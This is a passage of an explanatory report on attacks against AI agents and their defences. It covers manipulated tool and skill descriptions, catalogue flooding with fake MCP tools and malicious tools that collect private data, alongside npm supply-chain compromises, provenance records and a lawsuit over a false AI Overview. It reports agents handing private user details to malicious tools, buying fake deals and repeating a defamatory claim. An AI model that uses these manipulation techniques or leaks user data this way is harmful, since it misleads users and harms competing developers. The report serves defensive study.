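The retriever relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever compares the request's vector, q, with the vector m for each tool's name and description:

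similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The tools with the highest scores go on the shortlist. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) mostly used a shortlist of five.

For each of these tools, the model gets a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. A weather tool's description might say that it returns the current weather for a city, and its one input would be the city's name. The tool's developer writes all of this text, and neither stage involves reading the code or running the tool to check that the text is true. Open catalogues rarely check it either. According to Jawad and Brunel, the MCP Registry, Smithery and Glama don't review descriptions in advance by default, and publishing takes only a free account or a cheap domain.

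A tool has to get through both stages before an agent uses it:

chance of use = chance of reaching the shortlist × chance that the model picks it from the shortlist

Suppose a tool is shortlisted for 10% of requests, and the model then picks it over four equally good tools 20% of the time. The tool handles 2% of requests. If better wording makes the model pick it 80% of the time when it is shortlisted, it handles 8% of requests. Most of the experiments below measure only how often the model picks a tool that is already on the shortlist.

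### Preferences without an attacker

Models have strong preferences even between identical tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same function and description. GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80% of test cases and the second in 14%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 77% and the second in none.

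Part of this gap may come from the tools' names, which ended in 1 and 2. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that a number like this in the name could by itself greatly change how often a model picked a tool, perhaps because it looks like a ranking. They modelled their choice of tasks on *BiasBusters*, a 2025 study of tool-selection bias by Blankenstein and colleagues.

If two tools are identical and an agent always picks the first one listed, the user loses nothing, but the developer of the second tool loses nearly all its users. If the second tool were slightly better, the user would be worse off too.

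Models' preferences also vary by subject. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models chose from seven skills at a time, so random choice would select each about 14% of the time. Before any manipulation, GPT-5.1 picked the studied skills 22% of the time in data analysis and less than 1% of the time in document processing. The seven skills were similar but not identical, so some of these preferences may have been reasonable.

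### Persuasive wording

Faghih and colleagues then edited the description of one tool in each pair and tested every pair in both orders, so that position could not explain the result. Adding one sentence of self-praise made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than seven times as often as its unedited twin. A claim that the tool was actively maintained made GPT-4.1 use it more than four times as often. Claims about popularity had much less effect. When a description mentioned thousands of made-up GitHub stars, GPT-4.1 used the tool 11% to 18% more than its twin, and Qwen2.5-7B's choices hardly changed.

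Automated methods can find persuasive wording for a particular agent, but an attacker does not always need them. In ToolTweak, a language model rewrites a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using feedback on how often the agent chose the tool. Sneh and colleagues tested it on ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five interchangeable services for each. The average selection rate rose from about 20% to between 34% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 82% (DeepSeek Chat). But a fixed passage praising the tool, adapted from Faghih and colleagues' edits, outperformed the automated method on five of the six models.

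Luck may also account for a little of ToolTweak's gain, because each tool's reported figure is its best of ten rounds. If a tool's true rate is 20%, its measured rate over 100 requests will typically vary by about 4 percentage points, and the best of ten such measurements would average about 26%. That 6-point difference is large enough to matter for Llama's gain of 14 points, but is small compared with DeepSeek's gain of more than 60.

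Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, found a similarly small benefit from automation. Their attacker wanted an agent to call a tool that collects private data. In ten simulated settings, including finance and IT operations, optimised metadata succeeded 81% to 95% of the time across four models. When the attacker simply asked a language model to write metadata that made the tool attractive, that metadata succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

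Each agent held a made-up user's personal details and an instruction not to disclose them. The malicious tool requested these details as inputs, and the agents supplied nearly all of them. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The high success rates are for attackers who know what kind of work the agent does and which tools it has. Without that knowledge, the attack still worked 83% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, but only 39% on Qwen 2.5 32B and 23% on GPT-4o-mini.

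### Fakes that imitate one tool

In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai, Sun and Tao tested descriptions that imitate a particular honest MCP tool and contain no obvious self-praise. They developed the descriptions against Llama 3.3 70B, then also tested them on models they hadn't used in development. The fakes succeeded 90% to 92% of the time on GPT-5.

The list in these tests usually held one honest tool that could do the job, one fake and several unrelated tools. An agent with no preference between the honest tool and the fake would pick the fake about half the time, or slightly less because agents sometimes choose an unrelated tool by mistake. Two older attacks that Dai and colleagues tried for comparison got agents to pick the fake 43% to 48% of the time from lists of ten tools, which may be no better than chance. A harder test offered three honest tools that could do the job.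 An agent with no preference would then pick the fake at most 25% of the time, but agents picked it 76% of the time, which is clearer evidence that the wording worked.

Dai and colleagues also ran the Attractive Metadata Attack in their own set-up, where it succeeded 54% of the time on one collection of tools and 73% on another. These rates are well below the original 81% to 95%, so the success rate depends on the test as much as on the attack.

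Skills are harder to promote through their descriptions alone. Wang and colleagues got their largest effect by also changing the user's request. An attacker would publish a prompt, worded to match the attacker's skill, on a prompt-sharing site. This works only if the same person installs the skill and uses the prompt. The effect was much smaller when users wrote their own prompts.

| Experiment | Models | Tools or skills in the list | Selection rate before, or expected by chance | Selection rate with manipulation |
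|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneh and colleagues | Six | 5 | 20% | 34% to 82% |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 50% or less | 88% to 89% |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 50% or less | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, description only | Eight | 7 | 15% | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues, description and prompt | Eight | 7 | 15% | 64% |

The table leaves out Mo and colleagues because their main results compare the attack with other attacks, not with a plainly described tool.

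### Crowding honest tools off the shortlist

An attacker can also publish so many fake entries that all five tools on the shortlist are fakes, and then even a very careful model can't choose a legitimate one. ToolFlood does this with entries written to resemble users' requests. The attacker writes many descriptions, instead of the one a legitimate developer usually writes for a tool, and makes each close in meaning to a whole group of likely requests. A program then picks a small set of these entries so that as many sample requests as possible have at least five fakes close to them in meaning. A link farm also relies on many easily made entries, but it uses them to raise one page's ranking, whereas ToolFlood's entries fill the shortlist.

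Jawad and Brunel tested this on ToolBench, a collection of 11,759 tools. For each of ten tasks, they built fake tools from 100 sample requests and tested them on 50 others. An average of 145 fakes filled all five places on the shortlist for 91% of the new requests. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini, then chose a fake 95% to 96% of the time. When 200 fakes were written without particular requests in mind, they never filled the shortlist, and the models chose one at most 1% of the time.

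The 145 fakes are only 1.2% of the collection, but they appear to cover a single task. Attacking ten unrelated tasks would take about 1,450 fakes, or 12% of the collection, which a catalogue's operators would be more likely to notice. But smaller attacks also work. GPT-4o-mini chose a fake for 93% of requests when there were 25 fakes, and for 64% when there were five. Hundreds of fake listings have already appeared in real catalogues, as FakeGit showed, although they did not all target the same task.

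The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever the catalogue uses. Thirty fakes developed with a small, freely available embedding model filled the shortlist for 73% to 87% of requests on three other retrievers, one of them trained specifically to find tools. But the test requests covered the same tasks as the samples, and real users would ask for a wider range of things.

Crowding made less difference in a smaller collection of 199 tools. When Jawad and Brunel gave each attack ten entries in that collection, GPT-4o chose a malicious tool 77% of the time with both ToolFlood and the Attractive Metadata Attack, and 75% of the time with ToolTweak. An agent can therefore choose persuasive entries often even when some honest tools remain on the list.

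### Choosing products

Shopping agents have a similar problem, because sellers write most of what an agent reads about a product. Microsoft tested such agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where they searched, compared offers, negotiated and paid. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded no real harm from the experiment. Given 100 search results, most models took the first offer that seemed good enough, according to Coinlive's *Microsoft Shows AI Shopping Agents Still Struggle With Basic Decisions*. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b did this most, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time but gives whoever ranks the results a lot of influence over what the agent buys.

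Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, had nine models do Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake about 42% of the time on average, and Claude Opus had 684 runs without buying it. That makes a true failure rate above about 0.5% unlikely for this deal, but Claude Opus might still have bought a more convincing fake.

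An obviously fake deal contains a clue that a careful buyer can notice. Dai and colleagues tested descriptions meant to contain no such clue, so a model that does well on Manic's test could still do badly on theirs.

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. In November 2026, Visa tested agents on purchases such as televisions and laptops, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Agents based on Gemini and Muse did best. A wrong purchase is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless the experiment also shows what the agent buys without manipulation.

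A test of live chatbots found lower rates than Manic's experiment, but it measured what the chatbots displayed, and a person would still have had to visit a risky site and pay. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes the study, in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper away. The chatbots did worst on smaller brands and questions about regional websites, possibly because few reliable pages cover them.

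### How far the laboratory rates carry over

In a real catalogue, a single malicious tool would probably be chosen much less often than in these experiments, because it first has to reach the shortlist and may then face more rivals. When Dai and colleagues doubled their list from 10 tools to 20, the attack's success rate fell from about 88% to 80%. A list with many good alternatives would probably lower it further. But an attacker can publish more than one entry. With three fakes in the list instead of one, the rate rose to 95%.

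Most of the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models did not consistently resist manipulation better. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the full manipulation raised the average rate from about 10% to 77% for GPT-5.1, but only from 24% to 36% for the much older Llama 2 7B. The attack exploits a model's ability to notice that a description matches a request, and more capable models may be better at this. None of the tool and skill experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so these results don't settle how those models would behave.

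The experiments also give the models less information than some real agents have. The models chose based on names, descriptions and inputs, whereas Claude Code, in some of Island's runs, opened the suspicious repository and refused to recommend it. An agent that checks the repository in this way could catch a fake that fools a model in the experiments.

Changing an agent's choice of tool doesn't always harm the user. ToolTweak promoted ordinary services that were about as good as their rivals, so it mainly hurt competing developers. The same wording becomes dangerous when the tool it promotes steals data, as in Mo and colleagues' simulations.

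### Defences at the point of selection

Jawad and Brunel compared six defences against 100 fakes, with GPT-4o making the final choice.

| Defence | Agent chose a fake | Shortlist held only fakes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | |
| Filter out hidden instructions | 85% | 89% | The fakes contain no instructions |
| Add keyword search | 84% | 86% | Fakes can use the right keywords |
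| Remove near-duplicates | 84% | 75% | The fakes differ enough from each other |
| Favour a varied shortlist | 75% | 40% | Less relevant tools take some places |
| Favour tools with a good reputation | 69% | 56% | New honest tools lose places |
| Allow two tools per publisher | 41% | 0% | Publishers with several good tools lose places |

Without a defence, fake tools filled the shortlist more often than the agent chose one. This is possible because the agent could choose no tool.

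The limit on publishers worked best. With it, fakes took two of the five places on the shortlist, and the agent chose one of them 41% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random. But all the fakes came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill the whole shortlist again, so the limit is only useful if new accounts are expensive or difficult to create.

The reputation test gave the defence a large advantage. It ranked tools by 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × reputation, with a reputation of 1 for honest tools and 0.3 for fakes. A fake had to score more than 0.3 higher on similarity to beat an honest tool, yet the agent still chose a fake 69% of the time. If the reputation came from stars or downloads, an attacker could buy or fake enough of them to remove this disadvantage.

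Rewriting every description in neutral language helps most against plain self-praise. It cut Grok 3 Mini's selection rate for tools with the fixed passage from 89% to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Against ToolTweak's wording, Sneh and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's rate from 82% to 49%, but gpt-oss-20b's only from 74% to 63%. One reason may be that they rewrote the descriptions but not the names. When the attacker developed new wording against the defended agents, the rates rose to 60% and 68%, respectively. Rewriting also requires an extra model call for each description, though a catalogue could do it once and store the result. It may remove a detail that distinguishes two tools, and it won't correct a false claim that already sounds neutral.

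Warnings and filters did little against carefully written fakes. Mo and colleagues told agents to reject suspicious tools, which lowered the success rate of their best-informed attack by at most 7 percentage points. Dai and colleagues tried five detectors, none of which flagged more than 4.25% of their fake descriptions. Asking the user to confirm the choice may not help either. When people ranked descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), these fakes averaged 4.00 and the honest descriptions 4.03. Stricter filters can also block honest users. Wang and colleagues tested two that wrongly blocked 27% and 38% of unmanipulated inputs and still let the agent choose the attacker's skill in 47% to 48% of trials.

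A catalogue could instead run each tool on test tasks and rank it by performance, though none of these experiments tried this. Self-praise would become useless and developers would be rewarded for better tools, but somebody would have to write the tests and rerun them after each update. This ranking would also miss a tool that does its job well while stealing data, as Mo and colleagues' simulated tools did.

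The safest option for a company is probably a short list of approved tools. Jawad and Brunel exclude such lists from their main attack, because an attacker would first have to get past the review, for example by taking over a trusted publisher. A short list also makes mistakes less likely when there is no attacker. In Dai and colleagues' tests without one, accuracy fell from 82% with ten tools to 63% with 40. The company has to pay for the reviews, and its agents can't use a helpful new tool until somebody approves it. Approved tools also need repeated checks, since a tool can change after approval, as AIR's skill did.

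## Provenance records and the malicious packages that carried valid ones

A company that has approved a package still needs to check that each new version comes from the same project. Since April 2023, npm has let developers attach a signed provenance statement to a package, which records what source code a build machine used and what the machine did. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of several popular packages. Those versions had valid statements because they came from the projects' own build systems.

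### How npm provenance works

Most npm package pages link to a source repository, but npm traditionally accepted the author's link without checking it, which makes starjacking possible. Provenance replaces the author's claim with evidence from the machine that built the package. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains the process for packages built on GitHub Actions, a service that runs the steps in a project's workflow file.

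1. GitHub Actions gives the build job an identity token, a signed message that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The job creates a pair of keys for this release only. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them.
3. The job sends its identity token to Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free signing services. Sigstore returns a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to this build job.
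4. The job signs a statement that links the package's hash to a source commit and a workflow, and then deletes the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signed statement in a public log, where later changes are detectable.
6. npm receives the package and the statement, and checks the signature and the identity before it accepts the new version.

The signed statement, called an attestation, takes its outer format from in-toto, a standard that pairs a file's hash with a claim about the file. The claim follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that sets out what a build record should contain and grades build systems by how well they resist tampering. GitHub's example, for a package called sigstore, lists the package's hash, the commit, the workflow file release.yml and the repository's permanent numeric ID.

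A valid attestation proves that a build job with the stated identity signed a statement about exactly this file. If anyone changes a single byte of the package, its hash no longer matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who steals a developer's npm password can upload malware, but can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control. The attestation doesn't prove that the source code is harmless, that the maintainer approved it, or that nothing interfered with the build.

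In July 2025 npm added trusted publishing, which uses the same identity tokens in place of passwords. A maintainer registers a repository and a workflow file, and npm accepts new versions from that workflow. Packages published this way get provenance automatically (GitHub, 2025). This removes a password that attackers could steal, but anyone who gains control of the workflow gets valid provenance with every release.

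### The keyv attack

keyv is a small storage library that few people install on purpose. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, brings it in through two other packages, as the SANS Internet Storm Center points out. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray, according to Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) is more cautious and says the evidence would also fit a stolen credential or session. Snyk put together the sequence from GitHub and npm records.

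| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 to 09:17 | A commit adds two malicious files and a script that runs one of them during installation |
| 09:04 | Another commit adds files that can start the malware when a developer or coding agent opens the repository |
| 09:35 | The project's workflow publishes keyv 6.0.0 |
| 09:49 to 09:51 | Three reports of the problem appear on GitHub |
| 10:09 to 10:14 | Malicious versions of related packages follow |
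| 10:18 | The security researcher Charlie Eriksen posts a public warning |
| 10:28 | An eleventh package, ecto, appears with the same malware |
| 11:16 | npm still offers eight of the 11 malicious versions as the default |

The malicious files were already in the source code when the build began, so the workflow packaged and signed them like any others. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the entry for keyv in a public vulnerability database, states that provenance "attests build integrity, not source integrity". Anyone who checked the attestation would have found the right repository, the right workflow and a valid signature. The library also kept working normally, because its compiled code was identical to that of the previous test release.

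Reading the source code is usually a better check than reading a label, but an agent that opened a copy of this repository to inspect it could have started the malware, because one of the added files configured Claude Code to run a command at the start of a session. Snyk notes that this depended on whether the user had trusted the project's settings. GitHub also marked the commit that added these files as "verified", which shows that GitHub signed the commit but doesn't show that Wray wanted it.

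The malware was a worm that spread itself by stealing npm tokens from the computers it reached and using them to publish infected versions of other packages. Endor Labs had confirmed 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by the end of its first day of tracking. Other counts differ because the worm was still spreading and some trackers counted packages while others counted versions.

Most of the later releases, unlike the first ones, had no provenance. A rule that rejects a new version without provenance when earlier versions had it could have stopped many of them, although Endor Labs doesn't report how many of those packages had used provenance before. The rule would not have stopped the original 11 packages, which were a small fraction of those infected but had about 515 million weekly downloads in total. That figure counts some installations several times.

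### The attacks in May and June

The keyv attacker changed the source code. In the attack on TanStack, a family of web development libraries, on 11 May, the source code of the released versions was clean and the attacker hijacked the build. SLSA (2026) describes how this happened:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from their own copy of the code. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges, although nobody had accepted the change.
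2. This code put malicious files in the project's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. When a maintainer later started a normal release, the build loaded those files. The malware read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages published within six minutes. The release workflow never reached its publishing step because its tests failed, but the malicious versions' attestations still named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

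Unit 42 wrote that the packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this and places npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but its written Level 3 requirements do rule out what happened at TanStack. The mistake is an example of a label being overstated when repeated, since a reader who trusted "Level 3" would have assumed protections that the build didn't have.

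On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 of the company's packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attacker put a fake release workflow on temporary branches and left the protected main branch alone. npm accepted the packages because trusted publishing checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it was on. The attestations recorded the temporary branches correctly, but nobody compared them with the branch Red Hat normally used.

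npm's settings for a trusted publisher have no field for a branch, but they do have an optional one for a GitHub "environment", as npm's documentation shows. Project owners can restrict an environment to particular branches. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* estimates that closing this gap takes about five minutes per package. An attacker with enough access to change the environment's rules could still get around it.

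More malicious releases with valid provenance followed the keyv attack. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one in late August, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another in September.

### Repository names that anyone could claim

In October 2026 researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing that let an attacker publish new versions of someone else's package without tampering with its source code or build. Trusted publishing identified a repository by its name. If a developer, Maria, registered the repository "maria/calendar" as the publisher of her package and later changed her GitHub account name to "maria-dev", an attacker could register the name "maria", create a repository called "calendar" with a matching workflow file, and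 publish new versions of her package.

The malicious version would have a valid attestation with the familiar name "maria/calendar". Only the repository's numeric ID would differ, because GitHub never assigns the same ID to two repositories. GitHub's identity tokens and its sample attestation from 2023 already included this ID, but npm did not check it, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.

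Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over this way. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 each, so most were obscure. The researchers tested the whole attack only on their own package, and nobody knows whether criminals ever used the attack.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent ID. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it also tied older configurations to an ID, so some of the exposed packages may still depend on the repository's name.

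### Which checks would have worked

The attacks exploited different weaknesses, so checking only the attestation would not have caught them all. The Red Hat attack counts here as a case of a hijacked source because the attacker added files to the repository, though not to its main branch.

| Check | keyv (hijacked source) | Red Hat (hijacked source, temporary branch) | TanStack (hijacked build) | Bloom's flaw (wrong identity) |
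|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | No | No | No | No |
| Expected repository name and workflow file | No | No | No | No |
| Expected branch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expected repository ID | No | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated builds | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second person approves every source change | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent rebuild from the real project's main branch | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

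Requiring a second person's approval would have helped with keyv only if the hijacked account couldn't turn that requirement off. Many small projects also have only one maintainer. In Bloom's scenario, the attacker owns the repository and could approve the change from another account.

In an independent rebuild, someone else builds the package from the same source code on a separate machine and compares the results. This is a strong test of the build because the second machine doesn't share the first one's cache or credentials. But the software has to produce identical files each time, which many projects don't manage. A rebuild also wouldn't have exposed the malware in keyv, because it would have reproduced it.

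Waiting a few days before installing a new version requires none of this information and would probably have stopped the real attacks. The first reports about keyv came 14 minutes after its release. JFrog, which sells a tool that blocks new versions, says researchers flagged all the malicious packages in the May attack within 24 hours. Tenable recommends a minimum age of three or four days, which is longer than either delay.

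GitHub has also added defences that don't rely on provenance. According to InfoQ (2026), npm now blocks high-impact accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This block was in place by July but did not prevent the keyv attack, in which the attacker published through the project's workflow. Maintainers can also have npm hold a new version until someone approves it, and since September they can approve it only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). This later change is more relevant to attacks like keyv's, since it protects users if the scanner recognises the malware and the attacker can't approve the release or avoid this step.

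### What the records did for investigators

Valid provenance made these attacks easier to investigate, although it didn't protect users. The keyv attestation tied the release to a workflow and to source code that already contained the malware, so Snyk could rule out a simple upload with a stolen password. Missing provenance also helped Endor Labs distinguish the first releases from those that the worm published with stolen tokens. At TanStack, both workflow runs behind the malicious releases had failed. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

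Provenance can also correct mistakes in other metadata. OSV's entry for keyv correctly describes a hijacked release of the genuine package. But it also includes text from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, that calls keyv 6.0.0 "a lookalike of the popular keyv key-value package". An agent that read only that text might conclude that the real keyv was safe to install. The attestation shows that the release came from the real project.

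Provenance records only help where projects create them, and adoption is uneven. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most downloaded packages. Another check found provenance on only six of the top 50. Both samples are tiny and not a good guide to the rest of npm. Commit also appears to treat provenance and trusted publishing as the same thing, although developers could attach provenance for two years before trusted publishing became generally available.

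Commit uses provenance in the scores it gives packages. That is reasonable, since provenance protects against stolen passwords, but a score doesn't distinguish between "this project built the file" and "the file is safe". An agent that sees only the total gives keyv 6.0.0 the same credit for its provenance as a harmless release.

### Provenance for summaries and tool descriptions

An attestation for a package covers a file, but agents also rely on summaries, scores and descriptions, which need their own records. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. It describes entities such as web pages and summaries, the activities that produced them, and the agents responsible, who may be people, organisations or programs. A record could state that a summary "was derived from" a page and that a particular program wrote it.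 PROV doesn't require a signature, so a reader needs another reason to believe the record.

C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, defines Content Credentials, which attach a signed history to a photo, video or other file. The history includes edits and the "ingredients" that went into the file. A valid credential shows who signed the history and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the content is true. For example, someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen with a camera that signs its photos, and the new photo would have a valid credential.

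Two proposals from 2025 apply similar ideas to agents. PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues) extends PROV to cover an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls, so a person can trace a wrong result back through the steps that led to it. ETDI (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler) has developers sign the description of an MCP tool and give each version a fixed identity. If the description or the tool's permissions change, the agent has to ask the user for approval again.

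ETDI would catch a developer who quietly rewrites a tool's description after approval, but it would not have caught AIR's skill, because the skill's own files never changed. Developers can also sign descriptions that falsely praise their tools. The persuasive descriptions in the tool-selection experiments would have worked just as well with a valid signature, and perhaps better if the model treated the signature as another reason to trust the tool.

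### Tracing three summaries to one page

Records of inputs could solve the problem of false agreement. Suppose an agent is choosing a calendar library and finds three summaries from different AI services that contain the same claim, that outside experts have audited the library's code. Each summary comes with a record that lists its hash and the hashes of everything its author read. The hashes are shortened here to four characters.

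| Text | Hash | Hashes of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | a71c | 7e40 |
| Summary 2 | b209 | 3c19 |
| Summary 3 | c5f2 | 3c19, 7e40 |
| Newsletter article | 3c19 | 7e40 |
| The library's own home page | 7e40 | None |

The agent follows each list until it reaches a text with no inputs, which is a root:

1. Summary 1 leads directly to 7e40, the home page.
2. Summary 2 leads to the newsletter article, and the article leads to the home page.
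3. Summary 3 lists both the article and the home page, so both of its paths end at the home page.

In general form, where x is any text in the chain:

roots(x) = {x} if x has no inputs, and otherwise all the roots of x's inputs combined

All three summaries come from the developer's own claim, so the agent has only one source. By the earlier calculation, the odds should be 4 to 1 rather than 64 to 1. The agent can now look for the audit report itself, or for anyone who mentions the audit and learned of it somewhere other than the home page.

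Counting roots can still mislead. One team was behind the two blog posts and two preprints that started the bixonimania hoax, but they would count as four roots. Exact hashes can also split one source into several. The Sun Sentinel's page about United displayed the current date, so copies of the same article saved on different days would have had different hashes. Hashing only the article's text would avoid this if every service extracted the text the same way.

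A list of inputs also doesn't show which input a claim came from. If each service had also read a different unrelated page, the three summaries would trace back to four pages, but the audit claim would still come from only one. A more useful record would link each claim to a passage, but somebody would have to check those links, because a language model that misunderstood a page could also cite the wrong passage.

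The summarising model shouldn't write the list itself, because it could leave out a page or invent one. The tool that fetches pages could record each one as it delivers it and sign the list with a key that the model can't access. SLSA Level 3 likewise keeps the signing key inaccessible to the build.

### Why records get lost or ignored

Many websites remove embedded metadata, including Content Credentials, when they resize or compress an uploaded image. C2PA allows an invisible watermark or a visual fingerprint as a backup, so that software can look up the lost record. Recovering the record is harder for text, because a chatbot that paraphrases a page produces text with a different hash, and rewriting can also destroy a watermark in the wording. The link to the source then survives only if the chatbot attaches its own record.

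A missing record is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest texts often lose theirs. But if agents treat texts without records the same as texts with them, a manipulator can leave the record out. The rule against losing provenance is a possible compromise, since it penalises only publishers who used to provide a record and have stopped.

Provenance records can also reveal confidential information. A company's summary might draw on private emails or an unannounced contract, and a list of inputs would show how many documents its author used. Hashes hide the contents, but anyone who already has a copy of a document can hash it and check for a match. Someone without a copy can guess a short text, such as a salary figure in a standard letter, and test each guess the same way. Public logs like Sigstore's make this worse because their entries are permanent. A company could keep its records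 in a private log that only approved auditors can search, but then an outside agent couldn't trace anything.

Hashes need little storage. A standard one is 64 characters of text, so 20 inputs need 1,280 characters, which could still be longer than the summary. Ordinary software can compare the hashes outside the model's context and give the model one line, such as "three summaries, one source". Copies of the original pages need more storage, but without them a hash may point to a page that has since changed or disappeared.

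Checking attestations also takes a lot of work, and according to SLSA, few organisations can verify every attestation for all the software they depend on. SLSA therefore provides for a verification summary, in which one trusted organisation checks the evidence and publishes a signed verdict for others to use. This saves a lot of repeated work but recreates a trust cascade, because an error by the verifier reaches everyone who relies on the verdict. The damage is still easier to repair than with a copied antivirus label, because the verdict has a named issuer.

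Often, nothing prompts agents to check provenance. npm's website shows it as a green check mark, but an agent that installs packages from the command line never sees the site. According to a comparison by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, npm's own tool checks attestations only if the user runs a separate command after installation. By then, a script like the one in keyv has already run. The alternative tool pnpm can refuse to install a package version that has weaker evidence of trust than earlier ones.

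Nobody seems to have published figures on how often agents run such checks. Singla and colleagues found that agents often chose vulnerable versions when a patched one was available, which gives little reason for optimism. Agents also install so many packages that checking each one is less realistic. Bloom, which sells security software, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). These figures exclude the dependencies that each package brings in.

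Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages with a claimable repository name, though Bloom doesn't say that anyone had taken the package over. An installation tool that compared the repository's numeric ID as well as its name would protect the agent in such a case, whether or not the model checked.

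## Who is responsible when a chain of systems is wrong

A record of origin can show where a false signal started, but not who has to correct it or pay for the damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has taken that question to court. It is suing Google because AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

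### The lawsuit that Wolf River never faced

Around 2 September 2024, employees found an Overview that falsely described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over misleading claims about savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees. The Overview cited four web pages, and the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through each of them.

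| Page the Overview cited | What the page contained, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| Attorney general's announcement, April 2022 | A real lawsuit that lists ten solar-related parties and never mentions Wolf River |
| KROC News, same day | The names of the companies and lenders in that lawsuit, without Wolf River |
| Minnesota Star Tribune | Homeowners' complaints about hidden fees, but no state lawsuit against Wolf River |
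| Angie's List | A review that mentions neither a lawsuit nor hidden fees |

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint says this only of the first two. If another source did mention it, that would explain how Google's system combined Wolf River with a real lawsuit against other solar companies. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation, where every fact in the answer may be true of somebody but is attached to the wrong name.

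The Overviews changed with the wording of the search. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and called it ongoing, and another dated it to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. An agent that ran two of these searches could have noticed the conflicting dates.

Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so people who had heard the false claim may have helped lead others to it. Some of the answers also advised readers to file a complaint with the attorney general. According to PPC Land, Wolf River learned that several customers had done so. The false answers had led to real complaints, which another system could later count as evidence against the company.

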